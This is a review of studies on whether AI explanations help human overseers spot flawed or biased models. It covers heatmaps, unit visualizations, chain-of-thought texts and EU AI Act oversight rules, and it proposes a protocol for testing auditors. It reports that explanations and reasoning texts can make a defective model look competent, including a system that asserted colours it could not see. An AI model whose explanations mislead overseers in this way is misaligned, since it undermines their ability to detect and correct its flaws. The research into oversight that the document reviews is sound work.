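In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether written explanations help people find a specific defect in AI systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. To simulate this defect, the researchers secretly gave the system a greyscale copy of the picture in half of the cases, while participants saw the picture in colour. They used only questions that the system answered correctly with the colour picture and incorrectly with the greyscale one.

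Eighty people saw the answers alone, and another 80 saw the answers with the system's reasons. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and whether it was competent overall. The average ratings in the greyscale cases, combined across the systems and types of picture, were as follows:

| Ability | Answers only | Answers with reasons | Increase |
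|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 0.59 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 0.65 |
| General scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 0.48 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 | 0.34 |

All five ratings rose significantly when people saw the reasons. A helpful explanation would have lowered the rating for colours, or at least left it unchanged, and might have raised the rating for shapes. People who saw only the answers rated colour recognition about 0.26 points below the other three abilities on average, and with reasons the gap was about 0.37 points. The reasons may have helped people a little in locating the defect, but mostly they made the system look better even though it had just given a wrong answer.

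The participants are only partly to blame. The systems often guessed colours from the question or the context and then mentioned them in their reasons. One system given a greyscale picture wrote that the trees were green. A reader would naturally take this as evidence that the system could see green. Closer reading might not have revealed the defect, because the reasons hid it.

### Does trust follow understanding?

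People should trust a biased model less when they understand it better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found that they did, in surveys of 818 people, most of whom were not experts in machine learning. The model they were shown recommended loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Participants saw its recommendations in seven scenarios, with charts or tables of how factors such as age, occupation and sex had influenced each one. One scenario compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex. To measure comprehension, the researchers asked what the model would recommend, which factor mattered most, and which way the factors pushed the decision.

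Among the 438 people who saw one of six existing kinds of explanation, those with higher comprehension scores trusted the model less (a correlation of −0.28). A statistical analysis attributed nearly all of this link to the fact that people who understood the model better also saw more bias in it. A developer who took high trust as a sign that an explanation had worked would have been wrong. People's ratings of their own understanding were a better guide to their comprehension scores, but the correlation was only 0.33, so the ratings accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

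Kaufman and colleagues then compared a group who saw this biased model with a group who saw a fairer one, using a display designed to be easy to understand. On average, people trusted the fairer model more, by 0.44 standard deviations. If trust followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the fairer model would trust their model more than a random person who saw the biased one about 62% of the time, so one person's level of trust would be weak evidence of which model they had seen.

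Changing only the display also affected trust. In another comparison, both groups saw the biased model, but one had a more complicated display that let people explore how different inputs would change the output. That group perceived less bias and trusted the model 0.20 standard deviations more, with almost no difference in comprehension. Changing the display had nearly half as much effect on trust as making the model fairer. Participants also trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan.

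### Explanations of explanations

Developers can now ask a language model to describe a heatmap or chart in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants saw seven visualizations, including a heatmap of a circuit board and a chart explaining a patient's risk of death, with and without the written descriptions.

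With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were statistically significant. Truss and colleagues did not measure actual understanding, so participants may have learned something or only felt that they had. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and recommend adding comprehension checks and tests of whether people can detect errors.

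They also found that people whose sense of understanding rose more tended to gain more trust. This fits the idea that understanding leads to trust, but a persuasive text could raise both ratings without improving understanding. The text for the circuit board, for example, cited an earlier study in which heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them read the heatmap. The experiment also didn't compare sound models with flawed ones, so it can't show whether the text would have raised trust in a flawed model just as much.

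### What self-reports can stand in for

Self-reports are a reasonable measure of whether people find an explanation clear or are willing to use a system. They sometimes also reflect real differences between systems, as with the coloured shapes and the fairer loan model. In both cases, the evidence came from group averages. If average ratings differ between a sound and a flawed model with the same display, people have probably noticed something. Ratings of only one model can't show this, because a clearer or more persuasive display may raise them whether the model is sound or flawed.

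Self-reports of understanding and trust are much weaker evidence about an individual overseer. Someone who reports understanding a model may be no better at predicting it than someone who doesn't, and an overseer's trust may reflect the display or their own interests. To find out whether an overseer knows when they are guessing, an experimenter has to give them cases with known answers and ask how sure they are of each answer they give.

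## Can better displays or other kinds of explanation make differences visible?

In some forced-choice experiments, people who see explanations choose correctly more than nine times out of ten, so this kind of test can detect success. These explanations are pictures that show what one small part of a network responds to, rather than heatmaps.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

The small part, called a unit, is one of the grids in which an image network records where some pattern occurs. The unit's activation for a photograph is the average of the grid's values. Researchers commonly show what a unit responds to in two ways. They search a large collection for the photographs that activate it most, or they use feature visualization, in which a program creates a synthetic image by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation.

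*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs with synthetic images as explanations. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Ten people were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. Without examples, they were right close to 50% of the time. The forced-choice formula gives a d′ of about 2.0 for photographs and 1.3 for synthetic images.

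A second experiment tested how many examples people needed. Its 23 participants were right 73% of the time when shown one strongly activating photograph and 64% when shown one strongly activating synthetic image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right 91% of the time for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. People who had worked with such networks did no better than those who hadn't. Opinions of the synthetic images varied widely and were neutral on average, although the images clearly helped.

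A person could do well on this task just by matching pictures. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs, they can pick the dog without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole head. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph a unit responds to. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. People had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

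Crowd workers were right 67% of the time whether the examples were synthetic images or photographs, and other combinations did no better. Without any examples, people were still right 60% of the time, so the examples raised d′ only from about 0.36 to 0.62. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored between 68% and 73% with examples, so inattentive crowd workers weren't the main problem.

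### Are larger models easier to read?

A larger network might have room to give each pattern its own unit, which would make its units easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using Borowski and colleagues' original task. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, which had 7 million to 89 million adjustable values and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

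When shown photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. Networks that were more accurate, or whose decisions were more like people's, were no easier to interpret.

The 80% also depended on using the most extreme photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to 50% when they were synthetic images. Most photographs an overseer sees would activate a given unit far less strongly. People seem to learn which images produce a unit's strongest responses but not how it responds to other images.

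### Clearer synthetic images

Synthetic images made to explain large modern networks often look like noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called MACO to fix this. An image can be described as a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some very fine. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Earlier methods adjusted both and often made the fine waves much too strong. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the phases, which matter most when people recognise objects.

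*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes an experiment that tested MACO on people, using three networks and four separate groups. People who saw MACO's images had higher odds of a correct answer than people who saw images from the older method that Borowski and colleagues used. All the units tested were in the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as "white shark". A synthetic image that looks like a shark makes that unit easy to predict. Units in the middle of a network don't stand for named classes, so MACO may help less there.

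Saliency maps don't show what a network finds in the region they mark, and Fel developed MACO partly to show this. The maps may also have helped little in difficult cases because networks don't reason as people do. To address this, Fel trained networks to use the parts of an image that people use, and their accuracy also improved. But an overseer can rarely retrain the model under review.

### What a readable unit reveals about a model

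Borowski and colleagues caution that their task can't show whether such pictures help people compare networks. The 2023 study did compare networks, but only by how easy their units were to read, so a fair network and a biased one could score equally well.

An auditor would also have to find the right units. GoogLeNet has roughly 7,000 units. If only one of them caused a flaw, an auditor who examined 84 at random would have a 1.2% chance of including it. The flaw might also be spread over many units, each of which looks harmless.

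The biased face-recognition model may lack units that the fair one has, such as units that respond to dark-skinned faces turned to the side. Someone looking through the biased model's units would then have to notice that these were missing.

### Do different colours help?

Redrawing a heatmap takes much less work than inventing a new kind of explanation. Labarta and colleagues tested how well people could judge a classifier's predictions, and also compared three colour schemes for heatmaps. Two run from blue to red through a pale middle, and the third, Cividis, was designed for people with impaired colour vision. The colours made no significant difference to accuracy.

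That doesn't mean colour is unimportant. People performed close to chance with all three colourings, and if the heatmaps didn't contain the answer, no colouring could have helped. A fair test of colour needs a task that people can do with at least one version of the display.

Of the study's 455 participants, 78 said they had a visual impairment, usually colour blindness. They were about as accurate as the others but less confident, and they found that the task took more effort. If one person were drawn at random from each group, there would be about a 65% chance that the person without an impairment was more confident.

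This gap was larger with Cividis, at about 73%, and Labarta and colleagues conclude that accessible colours can make matters worse. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the published p-values for Cividis fit a comparison of roughly 110 people, not 455, and in a sample that small the gap could easily have been larger by chance. The study does show that an overseer with impaired vision may find heatmaps harder to work with even when a test finds no difference in accuracy.

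Research on other kinds of coloured maps suggests that no single set of colours is best. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people picked the odd one out of several maps of numerical data. In the first, people did best with rainbow colours and worst with shades of blue, although designers have long advised against rainbows. In the second, rainbow colours worked best when the odd map differed in its overall pattern, and a single hue worked best when the difference was in one small feature.

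Reda and colleagues explain that a rainbow colour scale divides a smooth surface into visible bands, which makes its overall shape easier to compare. If the same is true of heatmaps, the best colours for an audit depend on how the two models' maps differ, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Showing each map in two colour scales might be safer than choosing one.

Studies have also changed parts of the display other than colour. In the earlier study of highlighted text, bar charts removed the effect of word length. The comparison of heatmaps, contours and masks measured which maps people found acceptable, not whether they could tell models apart.

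### Do interactive explanations help?

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, let 24 people try interactive explanations for a model that identifies birds. The explanations were mock-ups of three types, namely heatmaps, lists of concepts such as "wings", and image patches that served as typical examples. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones:

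- Filtering let people hide the less important parts with a slider.
- Overlays connected places in the photograph with the names of bird parts.
- Counterfactuals let people change the bird, for example by making a red wing blue, and see how the explanation and the output changed.

People preferred overlays to static explanations and counterfactuals, and found that overlays made it easier to connect places in the picture with bird parts. Half found counterfactuals overwhelming. Six features with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and one change could alter several parts of the explanation at once. Most people dealt with this by changing one feature at a time and then changing it back.

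The study reports ratings, preferences and interviews. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. The explanations were mock-ups, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether people learned anything about a real model. People preferred overlays, but that is not evidence that overlays would help them find a flaw.

Counterfactuals may still be the most promising of the three for an audit, despite their low ratings. Six participants used them to correct a misunderstanding of a static explanation. An auditor could test directly for a pose bias by turning a face in a photograph and watching how the output changes, which a static heatmap doesn't allow. But the auditor would then learn mainly from the model's outputs, and the heatmap might add little.

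### Can people follow a model's written reasoning?

Many language models now write out a series of steps before they answer, which looks much easier to read than a heatmap. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which of these steps influenced a later one.

The researchers used the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, wrote for 15 school arithmetic problems. To test whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they removed the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice, so only the removal could change the result. Another language model compared the old and new sentences. If their meanings clearly differed, the removed sentence counted as an influence.

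Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Every question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. People saw how the target changed when the influential sentence was missing. They identified that sentence correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48% right. If people pick the option with the most evidence, as in two-alternative forced choice, 29% correct with four options corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15.

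Agreement between people was not a reliable sign that they were right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 10 (40%). Guessing would get at least 10 of 25 right about 7% of the time. People who took longer over a question or expected to score well did no better.

Participants' accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% for Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is much further below chance than variation between participants would explain, so people may have followed a misleading rule. But each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, and the analysis accounted for variation between participants but not between questions. Another set of questions might show a smaller difference between the models, or none.

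One example shows why the task is so hard. A problem asks how far James runs in a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model went on to a different one. The obvious choice is the earlier sentence that states the length of a sprint, but without it the model could still get the number from the problem.

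The test therefore measures only what changes the next sentence, which isn't always what changes the answer. Removing a remark such as "let me break this down" may lead a model to take different steps to the same total. People who fail the test could still be good at spotting where a calculation goes wrong or where the model relies on something it shouldn't. Overseers need that ability more than the one the experiment measured. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the text as a record of how one step led to the next.

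### Can a computer stand in for the viewer?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. If a program could predict how people would answer, researchers could try hundreds of explanations or displays and test only the best ones on people.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* proposes a simple program as a stand-in for the task with two photographs. The program uses the similarity measure LPIPS to compare each new photograph with the nine strongly activating examples. Each photograph's score is its highest similarity to any of the examples, and the program chooses the photograph with the higher score.

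The program's choices agreed moderately well with people's for units in the early layers of one network. The area under the ROC curve reached 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. Agreement was weaker for later layers, which is unsurprising because units there often respond to kinds of object, and two photographs of the same kind of object can look quite different.

The paper then uses LPIPS to look for combinations of units that are easier to understand than single units, scoring each combination by how similar the five images that activate it most strongly look. The human answers covered only single units, so the measure's agreement with them doesn't show that it works for combinations.

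A later measure of this kind does better. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) report in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* that its scores correlate well with human results. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a shorter version of the work, reports that the researchers also checked the measure's predictions in a new experiment with people, which is a stronger test than fitting answers they already had.

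Language models can also act as judges. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the passages that most activate each feature inside a language model, then rates how interpretable the feature is. The researchers checked its ratings against those of human annotators. But the ratings only measure how clear a feature seems, and a feature that seems clear may still be hard to predict.

### A simulated viewer that matches human thresholds

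Reda and colleagues simulated an earlier stage of vision. Their program passes an image through filters that respond to edges of different sizes and orientations, much as cells in the first visual areas of the brain do. It then summarises the responses in about 1,000 statistics, such as how strong edges in one direction are and how often two kinds of edge occur together.

The researchers tested it on an established task in which people see two scatterplots and pick the one with the higher correlation. A simple classifier learned the task from the difference between the two images' statistics, trained only on the correct answers, not on human responses. The researchers then ran 100 simulated participants on new scatterplots and estimated just-noticeable differences, the differences in correlation at which 75% of answers were correct.

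The simulated thresholds closely matched the human averages at all six correlations tested. When one scatterplot had a correlation of 0.4, for example, the other had to differ by about 0.1. Both people and the program needed smaller differences as the correlation rose.

The match in this curve's shape is more convincing than the match in its height, because nobody programmed in the expectation that strong correlations should be easier to tell apart. The height depends on choices such as the type of classifier, and a more powerful one might do better than people. The program didn't reproduce how much people vary, which matters if an organisation wants to know how its weakest overseers will do.

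### What to check before replacing people

Reda and colleagues list three remaining requirements for such a model: it must work for other charts and tasks, give worse scores to designs that people find harder to read, and make the same unusual mistakes as people. They add that it has no memory, attention or reasoning, so it can't replace user studies entirely.

Explanations of AI models add a further problem because an overseer who notices a difference must also interpret it. Training a classifier on the right answers teaches it what the difference means. In the face-recognition task, it might reliably pick the fair model even in the pairing where people leaned towards the biased one. Such a classifier can estimate whether a difference is visible, but not whether people will take it to mean the opposite.

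Before using a program in place of people to test explanations, researchers should compare its answers with people's on heatmaps from networks and explanation methods that weren't used to build it. They should compare individual answers as well as averages, since a program can match people's overall score while making different mistakes. A useful program would also reproduce known human errors, such as accepting heatmaps that mark too much.

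Once developers start using the stand-in to help design explanations, they have to repeat the check, because selecting the display with the highest simulated score favours displays that the program scores too highly. Using a stand-in to reject displays is safer, provided that it is at least as sensitive as people are.

### Would training help?

Training might help overseers more than a new display, particularly if they see a difference but misread it. Borowski and colleagues told people the right answer after every trial, and so did Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023. In the earlier experiments with importance scores and with misplaced heatmaps, people got feedback during practice. None of these studies reports comparing people who had feedback with people who didn't, so they don't show how much training would raise an overseer's d′.

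The experiment would be affordable. One group would judge pairs of heatmaps from many fair and biased networks and be told the right answer after each one. A second group would judge the same pairs without being told. Both groups would then take a test on networks they had not seen.

Suppose training raises participants' accuracy from 55% to 65%, or d′ from 0.18 to 0.54. An 80% chance of detecting this increase requires about 375 independent answers per group. If each person gives 32 answers in the final test, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, each group needs about 30 people. Training the networks would probably cost more than paying the participants.

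## What should audits and oversight that rely on explanations require?

An organisation can buy heatmap software, train its staff to use it and appoint an auditor without finding out whether any of these people can recognise a flawed model. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that oversight depends on this kind of ability. They define effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using an AI system, which requires overseers to detect errors reliably, including inaccurate and unfair outputs.

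Signal detection theory can be applied to oversight to separate how well overseers detect errors (their sensitivity) from how readily they report them (their criterion). Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both. In a heatmap audit, for example, the share of flawed models is a feature of the task, the map's colours are a feature of the system, and the auditor's training is a feature of the person.

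Measuring how well people detect unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness. People who see the same evidence may disagree because their standards differ. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), which studied people's judgements of companies, not AI, found that the amount of harm done had only a small effect on sensitivity but a large one on the criterion. It attributes the shift in criterion to people's ideas of what a fair standard would be. An auditor who hears how much harm a model has done might likewise change how many models they flag without getting better at finding the biased ones.

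*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes detection part of a wider framework. The framework requires that the relevant cues are available and that the overseer detects them and interprets them correctly. These requirements are similar to the five links between a model and a verdict.

Under the framework, an overseer who notices a problem also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a suitable intervention has to be possible. An audit that the company can ignore does not protect anyone, even if the auditor detects problems with a d′ of 3.

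Gaube and colleagues also distinguish at least three layers of oversight. Some overseers check single outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many outputs, and others enforce legal and contractual duties. Unfairness to a group may be visible only across many outputs, so a radiologist who is good at correcting individual reports may never notice that the system does worse for one group of patients.

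*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer must have: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the intention to reduce the risk. An explanation mainly helps with knowledge, and only if the overseer reads it correctly.

### What does EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the article that includes the 2026 amendments to the Act, the provider must enable overseers to:

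- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no minimum level of accuracy for overseers. A heatmap could be one of the interpretation tools, but supplying one isn't enough if it leads people to misinterpret the output.

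A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 but have been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing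 the Act.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't regulate the bias itself. It places this duty on the provider, although over-reliance partly depends on people's motivation and on how the deployer (the organisation using the system) arranges their work. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied on a system too much requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows.

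The only psychological bias that the Act names is automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. But an auditor might choose a biased model because its heatmap marks the parts of a face that the auditor would have marked. A warning about automation bias wouldn't correct that mistake, because the auditor is relying on their own judgement.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe ways regulators could test whether oversight works, from simple checklists to experiments with the overseers.

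A checklist might include whether overseers know they tend to trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. This is easy to carry out, but an organisation can pass even if its overseers can't detect anything. The overconfident crowd workers who judged a classifier's predictions from heatmaps could probably have met the first two requirements after a short course.

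In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and chose the right decisions to override. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that such experiments require expertise and money, that the results may not hold in other settings, and that it isn't clear how often an organisation should repeat them.

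They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That would miss organisations that clearly pass the checklist even though their overseers can't see the flaws. It would be safer to require an experiment whenever an organisation relies on people to catch a serious harm.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a proposal from a 2025 seminar to measure something close to this by comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. The comparison shows whether oversight helps, and if it doesn't, d′ and c can help to show why.

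### When flaws are rare

The next three calculations are illustrations with invented audits. In the first, an overseer reviews 1,000 models, of which 5% are flawed, and has a neutral criterion (c = 0). The results for two levels of sensitivity are:

| | d′ = 0.5 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models flagged, out of 50 | 30 | 42 |
| Sound models flagged, out of 950 | 381 | 151 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 22% |

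Even the overseer with a d′ of 2 is wrong about most of the models they flag, because there are 19 sound models for every flawed one. An experiment in which half the models are flawed would hide this problem, because the same overseer's flags would be right 84% of the time.

A stricter overseer would raise fewer false alarms but miss more flaws. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that one can calculate the best criterion from the overseer's sensitivity, how common the problem is, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best criterion is

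c = (1/d′) × ln[(sound models per flawed model) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If missing a flawed model does 19 times as much harm as rechecking a sound one, that ratio cancels the ratio of sound to flawed models, and c = 0 is best. A flag can then be worth raising even if it is right only 7% of the time.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion for an overseer with a d′ of 2 is about 1.5. This overseer would flag about 16 of the flawed models and 6 of the sound ones. An overseer with a d′ of 0.5 would need a criterion of 5.9 and would in practice approve every model, so the organisation would lose nothing by leaving this overseer out.

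### When several people review each model

Several reviewers can do better than one if their errors are independent and nothing misleads them all in the same direction. Averaging the ratings of n equally good reviewers partly cancels out their errors, giving a combined d′ √n times that of one reviewer. Four reviewers with a d′ of 0.5 would together have a d′ of 1, and 16 would have a d′ of 2.

Averaging reviewers' ratings works better than counting their votes, because a vote discards how strong each reviewer thought the evidence was. If 15 reviewers with a d′ of 0.5 and a neutral criterion each voted "flawed" or "sound", the majority would be right about 78% of the time. Averaging their ratings would raise that to about 83%.

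But reviewers who look at the same heatmap won't make fully independent errors, because an oddity in the map can mislead all of them. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the combined sensitivity is

d′ × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

If ρ is 0.25, 16 reviewers who each have a d′ of 0.5 would reach a combined d′ of only 0.92, and adding more reviewers could not raise it above 1. Giving reviewers different photographs or different kinds of explanation would help more than having more people look at the same map.

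The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification works differently, because both people must confirm a match. Suppose each has a d′ of 1 for telling true matches from false ones, a neutral criterion and independent errors. One person alone would confirm 69% of true matches and 31% of false ones, while a pair would confirm 48% and 10%. The pair's d′ is about 1.25, so the rule improves discrimination a little, but it mainly makes confirmation stricter.

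If both people made the same mistakes, the second check would change nothing. People may also check less carefully when they know someone else will check too. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring example and found that having two official overseers risked spreading responsibility too thinly between them.

### When reviewers share the same error

Majority voting lowers accuracy when reviewers tend to make the same mistake, as in the face-recognition pairing where people chose the fair model only 41.9% of the time. A majority of 11 such reviewers, voting independently, would choose it about 29% of the time, and a majority of 51 about 12%. An organisation should therefore not treat agreement among reviewers as evidence of accuracy until it has tested them on models with known flaws.

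An organisation that finds such a reversal can't reliably correct for it by reversing its reviewers' verdicts. Doing so would have helped in this pairing but not in the other, where people chose the fair model slightly more often than not. An auditor with two unfamiliar models doesn't know which case applies.

### A protocol for testing overseers

The following protocol is for an organisation that wants to use explanations to catch flawed models.

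1. Define the difference that overseers must catch, in terms of what the models do. For face recognition, a model might count as flawed if its error rate for dark-skinned people is at least 5 percentage points higher when they turn their heads. This also settles which standard of fairness applies.

Any such boundary is a little arbitrary, since a gap of 4.9 points is hardly different from one of 5.1. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) describes a version of the theory for problems that are a matter of degree, in which a single answer can count partly as a hit and partly as a miss. A simpler solution is to report results separately for small, medium and large gaps.

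The organisation should also decide in advance how sensitive its overseers need to be. To catch 80% of flawed models while flagging only 10% of sound ones, they need a sensitivity (d′) of z(0.80) − z(0.10), or about 2.1. That is about four times the highest value in the *HIVE* experiments.

2. Build several models with each kind of flaw, and confirm from their behaviour that the flaws are present. Include some kinds of flaw that the overseers haven't practised on.

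3. Include sound models, without telling overseers how many. Using equal numbers of flawed and sound models gives a precise estimate of d′ for the effort. But people may change their criterion when flaws are rare, so the organisation should measure c in a second test with a realistic share of flawed models.

4. Test the people who will do the job, with the time and instructions they will have in practice, and report d′ and c with their confidence intervals. If the true d′ is about 0.5, a margin of error of 0.2 requires roughly 310 independent judgements of flawed models and as many of sound ones. At one minute each, that is more than ten hours of work. It is therefore more practical to test a group of overseers than to certify each one, although some members may be much worse than the average. To pass, the group should have the required d′ at the lower end of the confidence interval.

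5. Give a second group of overseers the same photographs, outputs and time, but no explanations. When each group's d′ has a margin of 0.2, the difference between them has a margin of about 0.28, so showing a small benefit takes much more data.

6. Let the auditor choose the cases and the display. Suppose a flaw is visible in the heatmaps for 10% of photographs. An auditor who picks 20 at random has an 88% chance of including at least one of these, but a developer who picks them can make sure there are none. A developer can also choose a display that makes a model look good, as the carefully selected details did for the discriminatory bar-exam model. The auditor should write down how they will choose the photographs before seeing any heatmaps, to avoid a biased selection of their own.

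7. Test the models' behaviour directly. With about 140 photographs of dark-skinned people facing the camera and 140 of them with their heads turned, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15%, if the photographs are independent. That is far less work than finding out whether people can see the bias in heatmaps, and the result needs much less interpretation.

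The auditor should run these tests on every model, not just on those that look suspicious. In the first illustration, an overseer with a d′ of 0.5 and a neutral criterion approved 20 of the 50 flawed models, and testing only the suspicious models would have missed those 20. Explanations are still useful for suggesting what else to test. If a heatmap marks the hair in pictures of doctors and nurses, the auditor can check whether the model makes more mistakes about doctors with long hair.

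8. Repeat the test when the models, the display or the staff change, and from time to time even if they don't. Benk and Miller found that people who received an AI recommendation, alone or with an explanation, needed less evidence to say yes in the second half of the experiment than in the first. People without AI help did not change in this way. The experiment took about 35 minutes, so it can't show how far an overseer's criterion would drift over months of work.

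### Are laboratory tasks too unlike real audits?

Experiments in which crowd workers look at two heatmaps for a few seconds could underestimate how well a real audit would do. An auditor may have days to examine a model, can ask the developer questions and can request further tests.

Experiments could also overestimate how well overseers see differences between models. Participants usually know that some models are flawed and have been asked to look for them. Gaube and colleagues note that real overseers often have to watch a system passively for long periods, which people do poorly. Employers may also reward overseers for accepting outputs quickly.

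Both are reasons to make the test more realistic. An organisation could occasionally add models with known flaws to an auditor's normal workload, after telling staff that it will do so. It could then measure sensitivity under normal pressure, though collecting enough answers would take longer.

### Would experts do better?

Explanations would probably help some experts, since heatmaps did help factory inspectors and radiologists. But explanations did little to protect hospital clinicians from biased advice, and an expert on lungs or faces may not know how neural networks fail.

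An organisation that relies on experts is in the best position to find out whether they can see the differences that explanations are meant to show, since it knows who they are and can test them. If they do well, that is better evidence of their ability than a study of crowd workers.

### Do explanations have other purposes?

An explanation with a low d′ can still be useful. A rejected job applicant may want to know which part of their application counted against them so they can correct a mistake, and a developer may use heatmaps to get ideas for improving a model. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, argues that oversight can also make decisions more transparent and easier to challenge, and that the AI Act focuses too narrowly on reducing risk.

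An organisation can use explanations for these purposes without first showing that overseers can tell flawed models from sound ones. It would still need to check that the explanations serve those purposes, for example by testing whether applicants correct more mistakes. It shouldn't list the explanations among its safeguards against biased models.

In-Mind reports that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, despite limited evidence that the human reduces the risk. Publicly stating that auditors inspect a model's explanations could therefore create trust that the audit doesn't justify.

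### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

When experimenters plant flaws in a model, they often choose extreme ones, such as a bus detector that has learned to detect cars instead. Accidental flaws may be subtler, or may come in combinations that experimenters haven't thought to plant. If so, tests with planted flaws overstate how well overseers detect accidental ones. An overseer who fails such a test will probably fail in practice too, but one who passes may still miss accidental flaws.

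A natural flaw can also be easier to see in an explanation than a planted one. A heatmap can clearly mark a hospital tag on an X-ray, which is a natural flaw, but may not show a planted pose bias at all. The important property is how visible the flaw is in the explanation, so the test should include flaws that are easy, hard and perhaps impossible to see.

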